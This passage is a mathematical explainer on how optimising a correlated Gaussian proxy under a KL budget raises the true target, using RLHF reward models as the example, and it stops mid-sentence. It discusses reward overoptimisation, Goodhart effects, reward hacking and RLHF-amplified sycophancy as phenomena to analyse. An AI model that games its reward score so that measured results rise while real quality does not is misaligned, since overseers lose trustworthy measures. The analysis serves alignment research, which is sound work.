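# Target gain under exponential tilting by a correlated Gaussian proxy

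## The distribution, the proxy, the target and the KL budget

If a target and its proxy are jointly Gaussian with correlation ρ, optimising the proxy by exponential tilting raises the expected target by exactly ρσ_V√(2K). Here σ_V is the target's standard deviation before optimisation, and K is the amount of optimisation, measured as a KL divergence.

This situation is common because what people want is often too expensive to measure at scale. OpenAI gives the example of judging how helpful or factually accurate a language model's response is. A person has to check this carefully, so OpenAI trains a reward model to predict human preferences and optimises against its predictions. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka et al., 2026) mentions a physician's review of a drafted clinical note and a lawyer's verification of a legal brief, where a cheap automated judge stands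 in for the expert.

### Two scores on one set of answers

For a fixed prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible answer. These probabilities form the base distribution, p. A reward model gives each answer a score U, the proxy. A careful human judge with unlimited time would give the same answer a score V, the target. For most answers, nobody ever learns V. Optimisation here changes only the probabilities of the answers, not their U or V.

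Under the base distribution, the proxy has standard deviation σ_U and the target has standard deviation σ_V. These are the natural units, since a reward model's raw scores have no meaningful zero or scale. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) therefore shifts its scores so that the unoptimised model averages zero, and rescales the score that serves as the target to a variance of one. If the proxy is Gaussian, an answer two standard deviations above the mean scores higher than about 98% of the base model's answers, whatever its raw score.

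The correlation ρ is the covariance of U and V (the average product of their deviations from their means) divided by σ_Uσ_V, and it lies between −1 and 1. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) fixes a probability distribution over outcomes before defining ρ. This order matters because the same two scores can have different correlations under different distributions. A reward model's scores may correlate strongly with human judgement across a mixture of easy and hard prompts, but much less strongly among the answers to a single prompt. The correlation among answers to a single prompt is the relevant one for the running example.

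The same paper converts ρ into a noise-to-signal ratio, √(ρ⁻² − 1). If the proxy is the target plus independent noise, this ratio is the noise's standard deviation divided by the target's. It is 0.48 at ρ = 0.9, 1.02 at ρ = 0.7 and 1.73 at ρ = 0.5. The noise is therefore already slightly larger than the signal at a correlation of 0.7, which many people would regard as respectable.

Joint Gaussianity asks for more than two bell curves. Every weighted sum aU + bV must also have a normal distribution. For ρ strictly between −1 and 1, an equivalent and more useful way to put it is

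V − E[V] = ρ(σ_V/σ_U)(U − E[U]) + ε,

where ε is Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance (1 − ρ²)σ_V², independent of U. On average, then, an answer one σ_U higher on the proxy is ρσ_V higher on the target. This stays true however far out one goes: the line never bends, and the scatter around it never widens. That is a strong assumption about answers so unusual that the base model almost never produces them. It is also an idealisation in a duller sense, since a language model's answers are discrete and a Gaussian is continuous.

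### Goodhart's law

In its popular form, which OpenAI quotes, Goodhart's law runs: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart's original version, from a 1975 paper on monetary management, concerned statistical regularities that tend to break down once an authority leans on them for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms that the slogan runs together:

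- **Regressional.** The proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for noise.
- **Extremal.** Selection pushes into a region where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds, for instance towards answers unlike any in the reward model's training data.
- **Causal.** Someone intervenes in a way that breaks the link, like a teacher who raises test scores by altering them.
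- **Adversarial.** Another agent, with goals of its own, exploits the metric.

The jointly Gaussian model contains only the regressional mechanism, which Manheim and Garrabrant call the most fundamental of the four because it affects every inexact measure. Its effect is also fairly mild. Gao and colleagues work out the case where the proxy is a normal target plus independent normal noise, and optimisation raises the two in proportion to their variances. The expected target is then lower than the proxy value, but it keeps rising as the proxy rises. If the target falls under further optimisation in an experiment, either the noise has a different distribution or another mechanism is at work.

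### KL divergence as a budget

An optimiser turns the base distribution p into a new distribution q. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from p to q is

K(q) = KL(q‖p) = E_q[log(q/p)],

the expected log ratio of new to old probability, with the expectation under the new distribution. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. K is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is infinite if q gives probability to an answer that p never produces. People often speak of "KL distance", though, as Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, it lacks the formal properties of a distance. Swapping p and q generally changes the number.

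To see how large a nat is, suppose we keep only a fraction q₀ of the outcomes and discard the rest. Each remaining outcome becomes 1/q₀ times as probable, so the log ratio is the same for all of them and K = log(1/q₀). K is 0.69 nats if we keep the better half, 2.3 for the top tenth, 4.6 for the top 1%, and 13.8 for one outcome in a million. In settings such as summarisation, OpenAI could typically use reinforcement learning to reach around 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Keeping one answer in 22,000 also gives a K of 10 nats.

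For a language model, K is measured over whole answers, so it adds up across tokens (the word fragments the model writes one at a time). An average of 0.02 nats per token is a barely visible change in any one word choice, but it totals 10 nats over a 500-token answer.

Gao and colleagues describe KL as a resource that an optimiser spends, which is a good description as long as one remembers that using KL does not guarantee improvement. Keeping a random 1% of answers uses 4.6 nats, exactly as much as keeping the best 1%, but improves nothing. Gao and colleagues also note that changing a model in ways unrelated to the reward increases K without raising either the proxy or the target score. The gain from a given KL budget therefore depends on how the optimiser uses it.

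### Why the tilt is the best way to spend it

Suppose the optimiser wants a high expected proxy and pays for every nat. It chooses q to maximise

E_q[U] − K(q)/β,

where β > 0 sets the exchange rate: one nat costs 1/β units of proxy. The unique solution is the exponential tilt

p_β(y) = p(y) exp(βU(y)) / Z, with Z = E_p[exp(βU)],

which multiplies the base probability of each answer y by exp(βU) and then divides by Z so that the probabilities sum to one.

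The proof takes a few lines. Take any q with finite K(q) and a finite expected proxy, and work out its KL divergence from the tilt instead of from the base distribution. Since log p_β = log p + βU − log Z,

KL(q‖p_β) = K(q) − βE_q[U] + log Z.

Dividing by β and rearranging gives

E_q[U] − K(q)/β = (log Z)/β − KL(q‖p_β)/β.

The left side is the quantity to maximise. On the right, the first term is the same for every q, and the second subtracts a KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only if q = p_β. The tilt p_β is therefore the unique maximiser, and any other q falls short of the maximum by exactly KL(q‖p_β)/β.

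Dandapanthula and colleagues give this argument for a finite set of outputs. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, extends it to general spaces and stresses that it needs only the non-negativity of KL divergence, without calculus or Lagrange multipliers. The argument does require Z to be finite, which holds for any proxy with an upper bound. A Gaussian proxy has no upper bound, but its tail thins out faster than exp(βU) grows, so Z is finite at every β. With a heavier tail, Z can be infinite, in which case the tilted distribution is undefined.

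A toy case with three possible answers and β = 1 shows the mechanics:

| Answer | Base probability | Proxy U | Base probability × exp(U) | Tilted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| C | 0.20 | 2 | 1.48 | 0.53 |

Tilting raises the expected proxy from 0.70 to 1.35, with a KL divergence of 0.32 nats. Answer A becomes less likely but does not disappear, because tilting shifts probability smoothly and has no cut-off. The shift depends only on U, so two answers with the same proxy score keep their relative odds however large β becomes, even if a human judge would find one excellent and the other useless. Tilting therefore affects the target only through the target's statistical relation to the proxy.

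It is often more natural to fix the KL budget than the penalty per nat. Mroueh (2024) presents both the penalized and constrained versions of the problem in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, and an exponential tilt solves both. Pick the β at which the tilt's KL divergence equals the budget. Any other distribution q within the budget has a penalty no larger than the tilt's, and by the proof above its expected proxy minus penalty is no higher, so its expected proxy is no higher either. For a Gaussian proxy, such a β exists for every positive budget, so "the tilt at K nats" is unambiguous.

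### What training aims at, and what it reaches

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is an instance of this problem. Developers collect human comparisons between answers, fit a reward model to them, then adjust the language model to increase the reward of its sampled answers minus a penalty for KL divergence from the starting model. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations as of 2026 use such a penalty. The starting model is the base distribution, the reward model supplies U, and the penalty coefficient is 1/β. Much of the literature uses β for the coefficient itself, so a large β there means a weak tilt.

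The solution has many names. Dymetman traces it through physics, where it is called the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and through control theory, and notes that research on fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it independently. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) describes it as a generalised Bayesian update, with the base model as the prior and exp(βU) acting as the likelihood. Lambert calls it the "reward-tilted reference" in *Lecture 10*, a 2026 lecture that accompanies the textbook.

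A trained policy (the reinforcement-learning term for a model that chooses outputs) only approximates this distribution, partly because the KL divergence can't be computed over all possible answers and must be estimated from samples. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) examines four common arrangements, in which one of two estimators is placed in either the reward or the loss function that training minimises. Only the plain log ratio placed in the reward moves the model's parameters in the right direction on average. The same log ratio placed in the loss has an average gradient of zero, so the penalty has no systematic effect. The variant in GRPO, a widely used algorithm, does not optimise the intended objective either. When Shah and colleagues fine-tuned two open models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, some of the faulty arrangements made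 training unstable or caused it to collapse.

Other training runs do not aim for the tilt. Lambert points out that the equivalence holds only when the penalty is on, and that several recent recipes for reasoning models and agents, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, omit it. Gao and colleagues also set it to zero in most of their reinforcement-learning experiments. For such runs, the tilt gives an upper bound on the expected proxy rather than a prediction of it. Any policy with a KL divergence of K nats from the base distribution, however it was produced, has an expected proxy no higher than that of the tilt at K nats.

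## Deriving the gain under exponential tilting

Exponential tilting shifts the means of a jointly Gaussian pair of scores without changing the covariance matrix. Completing the square gives the size of each shift, and the same algebra gives the KL divergence.

### Completing the square

Write μ_U and μ_V for the means of the proxy and the target under the base distribution. The base density of the proxy is proportional to exp(−(u − μ_U)²/(2σ_U²)), and the tilt multiplies it by exp(βu). The exponent of the product is

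−(u − μ_U)²/(2σ_U²) + βu = −(u − μ_U − βσ_U²)²/(2σ_U²) + βμ_U + β²σ_U²/2.

The first term on the right is the exponent of a Gaussian with mean μ_U + βσ_U² and variance σ_U². The other two terms don't involve u, so they affect only the normalising constant, with log Z = βμ_U + β²σ_U²/2. The tilt therefore raises the mean proxy by βσ_U² and leaves its variance unchanged. Actuaries have known this one-variable calculation as the Esscher transform since 1932.

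The regression line of target on proxy, with its slope of ρ(σ_V/σ_U), carries the shift over to the target. The tilt reweights outcomes according to U alone, so the noise ε around the line keeps both its distribution and its independence of U. The mean target therefore rises by ρ(σ_V/σ_U) times the rise in the mean proxy:

ρ(σ_V/σ_U) × βσ_U² = βρσ_Uσ_V.

V still has variance ρ²σ_V² + (1 − ρ²)σ_V² = σ_V² and covariance ρ(σ_V/σ_U)σ_U² = ρσ_Uσ_V with U. Since both variances and the covariance are unchanged, so is the correlation.

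### From tilt strength to nats

For a single outcome, the log ratio of new to old probability is βU − log Z, which equals β(U − μ_U) − β²σ_U²/2. K is the average of this under the tilted distribution, where U − μ_U averages βσ_U². So

K = β²σ_U² − β²σ_U²/2 = β²σ_U²/2.

The log ratio depends on an answer only through its proxy score, so this is the KL divergence between the two distributions over whole answers as well as between the two distributions of scores. Karczewski, Blohm and colleagues (2026) derive the same value differently in *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising*. They fold β into the reward and find that K is half the reward's variance. They also find that K is the same in both directions, which is not generally true of KL divergence.

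Solving for the tilt strength gives β = √(2K)/σ_U. Substituting this into the two shifts gives

proxy gain = σ_U√(2K),

target gain = ρσ_V√(2K).

A budget of K nats thus raises the proxy's mean by √(2K) of its standard deviations and the target's mean by ρ√(2K) of its own. Mroueh proves that no distribution can raise the proxy's mean further with the same budget if the proxy's tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's.

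### A worked example

If ρ = 0.6, σ_U = 2, σ_V = 1 and β = 1, and both base means are zero, then K = 1² × 2²/2 = 2 nats. The mean proxy rises by 1 × 2² = 4, or two standard deviations, and the mean target rises by 1 × 0.6 × 2 × 1 = 1.2. The closed form also gives 0.6 × 1 × √4 = 1.2.

The 2 nats can be derived from the changes in the probabilities of individual answers. Since log Z = 2, the tilt multiplies the probability of an answer with proxy score U by exp(U − 2). An answer at the old mean, U = 0, becomes about seven times less likely, an answer at U = 2 keeps its old probability, and an answer at the new mean, U = 4, becomes about seven times more likely. The log of this factor, U − 2, has an average of 4 − 2 = 2 under the new distribution, which is K.

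Tilting does not change the variance of either score. After tilting, the target is Gaussian with mean 1.2 and standard deviation 1, so about 12% of the tilted model's answers still fall below the base model's average on the target, compared with about 2% on the proxy.

Changing only the tilt strength gives this table:

| K (nats) | β | Proxy gain | Target gain | Target gain per further nat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
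| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 1.2 | 0.30 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 2.4 | 0.15 |

Each row doubles the gain of the row above and requires four times as many nats. The last column is the derivative of the gain with respect to K, which is ρσ_V/√(2K). The first half nat raises the target by 0.6, while the six nats between the second and third rows raise it by 1.2. Returns diminish because the gain is proportional to β and K is proportional to β². They would diminish at the same rate with a perfect proxy, so a flattening target curve is not in itself evidence that the proxy is bad.

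### The slope of the target is a covariance

The Gaussian calculation is a special case of an identity that holds much more widely. Write E_β, Var_β and Cov_β for expectation, variance and covariance under the tilt of strength β. Then

dE_β[V]/dβ = Cov_β(U, V).

To derive it, write the expected target as a ratio, E_β[V] = E_p[V exp(βU)]/E_p[exp(βU)]. Differentiating exp(βU) with respect to β brings down a factor of U, so the quotient rule gives

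E_p[UV exp(βU)]/Z − (E_p[V exp(βU)]/Z) × (E_p[U exp(βU)]/Z) = E_β[UV] − E_β[V]E_β[U],

and the right-hand side is the covariance. The argument needs expectations that stay finite near β, so that one can differentiate inside them. Gaussian scores meet this condition at every β.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove the identity for any bounded property of an answer. They study sycophancy, so V is 1 if the answer endorses a user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. The covariance is then p(1 − p) times the amount by which the mean reward of endorsing answers exceeds that of other answers, where p is the probability that the model endorses the belief. Light optimisation therefore makes a model more sycophantic on a prompt if endorsing answers score higher on average. It has almost no effect if the model hardly ever endorses the belief, since p(1 − p)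 is then close to zero.

The score used for tilting can also be the model's own log-probability rather than a reward model's output, as in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026). Tilting then favours answers to which the model already assigns high probability. By the same identity, this sharpening raises the expected reward as long as more likely answers also tend to have higher reward.

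Setting V = U in the identity shows that the slope of the expected proxy is Var_β(U). This is never negative, so a stronger tilt never lowers the expected proxy, though it may lower the expected target. *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) compares the two slopes and notes that if the proxy's is positive and the target's is zero or negative, the measured score rises while the true value stalls or falls.

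A similar calculation gives the rate at which the tilt uses up nats. Since K = βE_β[U] − log Z, and the derivative of log Z is E_β[U],

dK/dβ = βVar_β(U).

Dividing one slope by the other,

dE_β[V]/dK = (1/β) × Cov_β(U, V)/Var_β(U).

The second factor is the slope of the regression of target on proxy under the current tilt. For the proxy itself this slope is 1, so at the margin the proxy rises by 1/β per nat. This equals the penalty per nat in the penalised objective, as it should at an optimum.

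### Why joint Gaussianity matters

If the scores are jointly Gaussian, tilting shifts their distribution without changing its shape, so Cov_β(U, V) = ρσ_Uσ_V and Var_β(U) = σ_U² for every β. The target gain therefore has constant slope ρσ_Uσ_V in β, and integrating from 0 to β gives βρσ_Uσ_V. The slope of K is βσ_U², which integrates to β²σ_U²/2. Completing the square gives the same results.

The constancy also follows from the function log E_p[exp(βU + γV)], whose second derivatives are the variances and covariance of U and V under a tilt by both scores at once. For jointly Gaussian scores, this function is quadratic in β and γ, so its second derivatives are constant. Karczewski and colleagues use the same property in their proof.

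Even when the outcome is Gaussian, a reward that is quadratic in it is not, and the reward's covariance with other scores can change along the tilt. *How to Guide Your Flow* (2026) works out a case in which the outcome x is Gaussian with variance σ² and the reward is −(x − a)², which is highest at x = a. Tilting with strength λ produces another Gaussian with the smaller variance σ²/(1 + 2λσ²). With σ = 1 and λ = 1, the variance falls by two thirds.

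The closed form also holds approximately in other cases when the budget is small. For any scores whose exponential moments are finite near zero, the gain is βCov(U, V) and K is β²σ_U²/2 to leading order in β. The target gain is therefore ρσ_V√(2K) to leading order whenever ρ ≠ 0.

### Computing the gain from base samples

The slope identity requires the covariance at every tilt strength along the way. An alternative gives the whole gain at once, from the base distribution alone:

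E_β[V] − E_p[V] = Cov_p(V, exp(βU)/Z).

The second argument is the factor by which the tilt multiplies an answer's probability. Shapira and colleagues prove this version too, and so does *Steered Not Stirred* (Sargood, Gallup and colleagues, 2026), which combines several easily evaluated rewards to steer a generative model towards a reward that can't be queried. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) uses a covariance formula for the gain to compute how much reward a model loses by training on a proxy instead of the true reward.

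If U and V are jointly Gaussian, Stein's lemma gives Cov(V, f(U)) = Cov(U, V) × E[f′(U)] for any smooth f that doesn't grow too fast. Here f(U) = exp(βU)/Z, which has derivative βf(U) and averages 1 under the base distribution, so E[f′(U)] = β. The gain, Cov(V, f(U)), is therefore Cov(U, V) × β = βρσ_Uσ_V.

The formula also lets anyone with a sample of base answers, scored on both proxy and target, estimate the gain of a tilt without training anything. The estimate degrades quickly as the tilt gets stronger, because a few high-scoring answers carry most of the weight. In the Gaussian case, n base answers are equivalent to roughly n × exp(−2K) draws from the tilted distribution, by the usual measure of effective sample size. At K = 2 nats, 10,000 answers are equivalent to about 180 draws. At 8 nats, they are equivalent to about a thousandth of one draw, which makes the estimate useless.

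### The geometric picture

Now let each outcome be a point x in d-dimensional space, and let the base distribution be the standard Gaussian, with density proportional to exp(−|x|²/2). Both scores are linear:

U = μ_U + σ_U(a·x) and V = μ_V + σ_V(b·x),

where a and b are vectors of length one. The proxy rises fastest in the direction a, and the target in the direction b. The coordinates of x are independent with variance one, so the covariance of U and V is σ_Uσ_V(a·b). The correlation is therefore ρ = a·b, the cosine of the angle between the two directions. Two dimensions are enough to represent any jointly Gaussian pair in this way.

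Completing the square works as before, except that it now moves a whole cloud of points:

−|x|²/2 + βσ_U(a·x) = −|x − βσ_Ua|²/2 + a constant.

The tilt shifts the centre of the cloud by s = βσ_Ua, straight along the proxy's direction. K is |s|²/2, half the squared length of the shift, so a budget of K nats pays for a step of length √(2K). The target rises only with the part of the step that lies along b, which gives

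σ_V(b·s) = σ_V × |s| × cos(angle) = ρσ_V√(2K).

In the worked example, the step has length 2 and is at an angle of 53° to the target's direction, so the cloud moves 1.2 units along that direction and 1.6 units at right angles to it. The sideways movement raises the proxy but does not change the target. Even at a correlation of 0.9, the proxy points 26° away from the target, and at 0.5 the angle is 60°. At a right angle the target does not change however large the budget, and at an obtuse angle it falls.

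The result does not depend on the number of dimensions d. A language model's answers differ in many ways that affect neither score. These differences correspond to directions perpendicular to both a and b, and the tilt does not shift the distribution along them.

The picture also gives the KL divergence between two optimised models, which is half the squared distance between the centres of their shifted clouds. Suppose one developer tilts by the proxy and another, with access to the true scores, tilts by the target, and each model ends up 2 nats from the base model. Their steps have length 2 and lie 53° apart, so the squared distance between the endpoints is 4 + 4 − 2 × 4 × 0.6 = 3.2. The divergence between the two models is therefore 1.6 nats, nearly as large as each model's divergence from the base model. Karczewski and colleagues state, without the geometry, the general rule that the divergence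 between the tilts of two jointly Gaussian rewards is half the variance of the difference between the rewards, again with β folded into the rewards.

### The scale of the proxy

The proxy's standard deviation σ_U appears in the gain at a given β but not in the gain at a given K, because tilting depends on the proxy only through the product βU. If we multiply every proxy score by 10, β = 0.1 on the new scale produces the same distribution as β = 1 on the old one, so K and the target gain are also the same. Adding a constant to every score changes nothing, because dividing by Z cancels it.

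But if β stays at 1 when the scores are multiplied by 10, σ_U in the worked example rises to 20 and K rises from 2 nats to 200. Readers therefore can't tell much about how hard a model was optimised from a published β, or from the penalty coefficient 1/β, unless they also know the spread of the reward. One remedy is to standardise the proxy first. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) rescales it to mean zero and variance one under the starting policy, which makes β equal to √(2K) for jointly Gaussian scores. Karczewski and colleagues do much the same in an experiment with a molecule generator, tilting by linear predictors of chemical properties, each divided by its own standard deviation, at strengths from −5 to 5. If the predictor were exactly Gaussian, a strength of 5 would shift its mean by five standard deviations and give a K of 12.5 nats.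 The measured properties moved steadily in the requested direction over the whole range.

This invariance holds only when the proxy is shifted or multiplied by a positive constant. Applying a nonlinear function to the proxy, such as one that squashes scores into the range 0 to 1, changes which answers the tilt favours and by how much. It also makes a Gaussian proxy non-Gaussian.

Scale also matters when a single β is used for many prompts, as it usually is in training. The closed form then holds for each prompt separately, and the KL divergence is larger on prompts where the proxy varies more. Suppose half the prompts have σ_U = 1 and the other half σ_U = 3, with ρ = 0.6, σ_V = 1 and β = 1 throughout. The gain is 0.6 at 0.5 nats on the first half and 1.8 at 4.5 nats on the second, which averages to 1.2 at 2.5 nats. Applying the closed form to the average of 2.5 nats would give 1.34, which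 overstates the average gain here.

### The value of the regularised objective

The tilt maximises the expected proxy minus K/β. For a Gaussian proxy, the maximum is

μ_U + βσ_U² − (β²σ_U²/2)/β = μ_U + βσ_U²/2,

or βσ_U²/2 above the base mean. It equals (log Z)/β, as the general proof requires. The penalty cancels exactly half of the proxy gain: in the worked example the proxy rises by 4, the penalty is 2, and the objective ends up 2 above its starting value. Neither σ_V nor ρ appears in it. A developer who watches only this number during training would see the same curve with an excellent proxy as with a worthless one.

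Dandapanthula and colleagues therefore judge the trained model by E[V] − K/β, the same objective with the target in place of the proxy. They bound how far this falls short of the best achievable value, which tilting by the target itself would reach. The bound is (β/2) × Var(V − U) times a coverage factor. The variance is over the answers that experts labelled, and the coverage factor reflects how much more likely optimisation could make an answer than it was in that sample.

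For jointly Gaussian scores, the shortfall is exactly (β/2) × Var(V − U), where the variance is taken under the base distribution. The shortfall is 1/β times the KL divergence between the two tilts, by the same argument that established the tilt as the optimum, and that divergence is half the variance of β(V − U). No coverage factor is needed because tilting doesn't change the variance of the proxy's error.

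If proxy and target are in the same units and have the same standard deviation σ, the shortfall is β(1 − ρ)σ². Subtracting it from the best achievable improvement, βσ²/2, leaves βσ²(ρ − 1/2). With the KL penalty weighted the same for the target as for the proxy, tilting by the proxy beats leaving the model unchanged only when the correlation exceeds 0.5, whatever the tilt strength. If the correlation is positive but below 0.5, the expected target still rises, but by less than the penalty.

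## How the correlation limits the gain

With a budget of K nats, an optimiser can gain at most σ_V√(2K) on the target. If it uses only a proxy whose correlation with the target is ρ, it can gain at most ρ times as much. Exponential tilting reaches the first limit when it tilts by the target and the second when it tilts by the proxy.

### The ceiling for any distribution

Take any distribution q within K nats of the base distribution. Its KL divergence from a tilt is never negative, which is also what made the tilt optimal. For a tilt by the target with strength t > 0, this gives the entropy inequality,

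t × E_q[V] ≤ K + log E_p[exp(tV)].

For a Gaussian target the last term is tμ_V + t²σ_V²/2. Subtracting tμ_V from both sides and dividing by t leaves

target gain ≤ K/t + tσ_V²/2.

This holds for every positive t, so we get the best bound by minimizing the right side over t. The minimum is at t = √(2K)/σ_V, where the two terms are equal and add up to σ_V√(2K).

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) makes this argument for language models and traces the square root to *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (Russo and Zou, 2015). The earlier paper considers an analyst who computes many estimates from one dataset and then chooses which to report. The reported estimate is biased, on average, by at most σ√(2I), where σ measures the noise in each estimate and I is the mutual information between the choice and the estimates. Mutual information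 is the average KL divergence between the distribution of the estimates given the choice and their unconditional distribution, so this is the same ceiling averaged over the possible choices. If the analyst fixes the choice in advance, I = 0 and there is no bias. If the analyst reports the strongest of 2,000 candidate genes, I is at most log 2,000 = 7.6 nats, so the bias is at most 3.9σ.

Mroueh applied the bound to language model alignment and stressed that a better training algorithm cannot exceed it. Only a different base model can raise the bound, for instance one whose answers vary more in quality. The bound also applies to losses, since no distribution within K nats of the base model can lower the expected target by more than σ_V√(2K). For a Gaussian target, a KL budget therefore also limits the damage from a bad proxy.

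### The ceiling for rules that see only the proxy

A rule that sees only the proxy multiplies the base probability of each answer by some function of U. As under tilting, answers with the same proxy score keep their relative odds, and Sargood and colleagues prove the corresponding statement for any number of proxies. The distribution of the target at a given proxy score therefore stays as it was under the base distribution, and so does the regression line. Averaging along that line gives

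E_q[V] − μ_V = ρ(σ_V/σ_U)(E_q[U] − μ_U).

The first ceiling applies to the proxy too, so the last bracket is at most σ_U√(2K). The σ_U cancels, and for positive ρ

target gain ≤ ρσ_V√(2K).

Tilting by the proxy achieves this gain. A rule of this kind falls short only if it raises the expected proxy by less than σ_U√(2K), as best-of-n sampling does.

A trained language model does not strictly follow such a rule, because training may favour whichever of two equally scored answers the network learns more easily. That preference may help or harm the target, so the measured gain can be somewhat above ρσ_V√(2K), but never above σ_V√(2K).

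### Where the nats go

We can also explain the factor ρ in terms of the budget. By the chain rule, the KL divergence between two joint distributions of U and V is the divergence between their marginal distributions of V plus the average divergence between their conditional distributions of U given V.

Tilting by the proxy shifts the target's mean by ρ√(2K) standard deviations. As before, the KL divergence is half the square of this shift, so the first part is ρ²K.

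The second part concerns answers of equal target value. The proxy's mean rises by σ_U√(2K) overall, and the rise in the target accounts for ρ²σ_U√(2K) of that. Among answers of equal target value, the proxy's mean rises by the remaining (1 − ρ²)σ_U√(2K). Its standard deviation among these answers is σ_U√(1 − ρ²), so the shift is √(1 − ρ²) × √(2K) standard deviations and uses (1 − ρ²)K of the K nats.

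In the earlier example with ρ = 0.6 and K = 2, only 0.72 of the 2 nats change the distribution of the target. The other 1.28 nats make answers score higher than usual for their quality. These two amounts are half the squares of the movements in the geometric picture, 1.2 and 1.6.

A direct tilt on the target would reach the same gain with ρ²K nats. Matching a direct tilt by means of the proxy therefore takes 1/ρ² times the nats:

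| Correlation | Share of nats that moves the target | Gain at 2 nats | Nats for a gain of 2σ_V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 2.0σ_V | 2 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 1.8σ_V | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 1.4σ_V | 4.1 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 1.0σ_V | 8 |
| 0.3 | 9% | 0.6σ_V | 22 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the same target gain takes four times as many nats as it would with a perfectly correlated proxy. Nats are logarithmic, so going from 2 nats to 8 means going from keeping about one answer in seven to keeping one in 3,000. The 22 nats in the last row correspond to keeping one answer in about 4.5 billion.

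### When the proxy is the target plus noise

The simplest model of an imperfect proxy is U = V + η, where η is a Gaussian error independent of the target. The covariance of U and V is then Var(V), so

ρ² = Var(V)/Var(U) = Var(V)/(Var(V) + Var(η)).

Proxy and target are now in the same units, so we can compare their gains directly. The proxy gains σ_U√(2K) and the target gains ρσ_V√(2K). Since σ_V = ρσ_U, the target's gain is ρ² times the proxy's. If the proxy's error has the same variance as the target, ρ is about 0.71 and the target gains half as much as the proxy.

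Gao and colleagues give the matching identity for a single outcome. In the present notation it is

E[V | U = u] = E[V] + (u − E[U]) × Var(V)/(Var(V) + Var(η)).

The proof covers a Gaussian target with Gaussian error. The result also holds approximately for non-Gaussian error confined to a narrow range, with a discrepancy that shrinks faster than the error's variance.

At a fixed tilt strength β, this kind of noise does not reduce the target gain, which is β Cov(U, V) = β Var(V) regardless of Var(η). The noise does increase the KL divergence, which is K = β²(Var(V) + Var(η))/2. If a developer holds β constant while the reward model gets noisier, the true improvement stays the same, but the reported improvement grows and the model ends up further from where it started.

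The gap between the proxy's gain and the target's gain depends on the proxy's units. If we shrink every deviation of U from its mean by the factor ρ², the proxy becomes the best prediction of the target, apart from a constant, and its average gain equals the target's. Like any rescaling of the proxy, this does not change the target gain available from K nats. Gao and colleagues plot both gains against √K and interpret the difference between the slope of the proxy curve and that of the linear part of the target curve as the amount of regressional Goodhart. But they also rescale each proxy after training to fit a validation set, which changes the proxy's slope and therefore the difference. The target's gain divided by σ_V√(2K) does not depend on the proxy's units, and for a tilt with jointly Gaussian scores it equals ρ.

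### The distance from the ideal tilt

Units also matter for how closely a proxy's tilt resembles the tilt by the target at the same β. Karczewski and colleagues prove that, for jointly Gaussian scores,

KL(proxy tilt‖target tilt) = (1 − R²) × KL(base‖target tilt),

where R² = 1 − Var(V − U)/Var(V) is the coefficient of determination of the proxy as it stands, without any refitting. It equals ρ² only if the proxy already has the scale of a regression prediction, so that the target rises by one unit on average for each unit of the proxy.

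If the proxy and target instead have equal standard deviations, R² is 2ρ − 1. At ρ = 0.6 this gives 0.2, which is consistent with the 1.6 nats between the two developers' models in the earlier example. Shrinking the proxy to a regression prediction would reduce the 1.6 nats to 0.64 × 2 = 1.28. At ρ = 0.5 with equal standard deviations, R² is zero and the proxy tilt is as far from the ideal as the base distribution is, and below 0.5 it is further away.

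The penalised objective E[V] − K/β had the same threshold, and shrinking the proxy removes it there too. For any positive correlation, tilting by the shrunken proxy then achieves a fraction ρ² of the best possible improvement in that objective. Shrinking the proxy only reduces the tilt, and when the standard deviations are equal, it is the same as replacing β by ρβ.

Tilting by the regression prediction gets as close to the ideal tilt as any use of the proxy can. For bounded scores, Sargood and colleagues show that every tilt by a function of the proxies stays at least a certain KL divergence from the ideal tilt, because it cannot change the relative probabilities of outcomes with equal proxy scores. For jointly Gaussian scores, the chain rule shows that this minimum is 1 − ρ² times the divergence between the ideal tilt and the base distribution, and tilting by the regression prediction attains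 it.

In the molecule generator of Karczewski and colleagues, for example, linear predictors of six chemical properties have R² between 0.59 and 0.80 on held-out molecules. If the scores were jointly Gaussian, an exact tilt by the predictor would remove between 59% and 80% of the divergence from the ideal tilt. The generator was a larger source of error than the predictor, since its divergence from the exact tilt by the predictor was still 51–56% of the untilted model's.

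### Averaging several proxies

Averaging proxies with different errors can raise the correlation. Suppose four proxies each equal the target plus an independent error with the same variance as the target. A single proxy has ρ² = 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. Averaging the four divides the error variance by four, so ρ² = 1/(1 + 1/4) = 0.8. The correlation rises from 0.71 to 0.89. At a given budget the target gain grows by 26%, and a given gain needs 37.5% fewer nats.

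Independent errors are a generous assumption for reward models, which often share training data and architecture. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a standard formula for the general case. If J errors each have variance σ_η² and an average pairwise correlation r, their mean has variance

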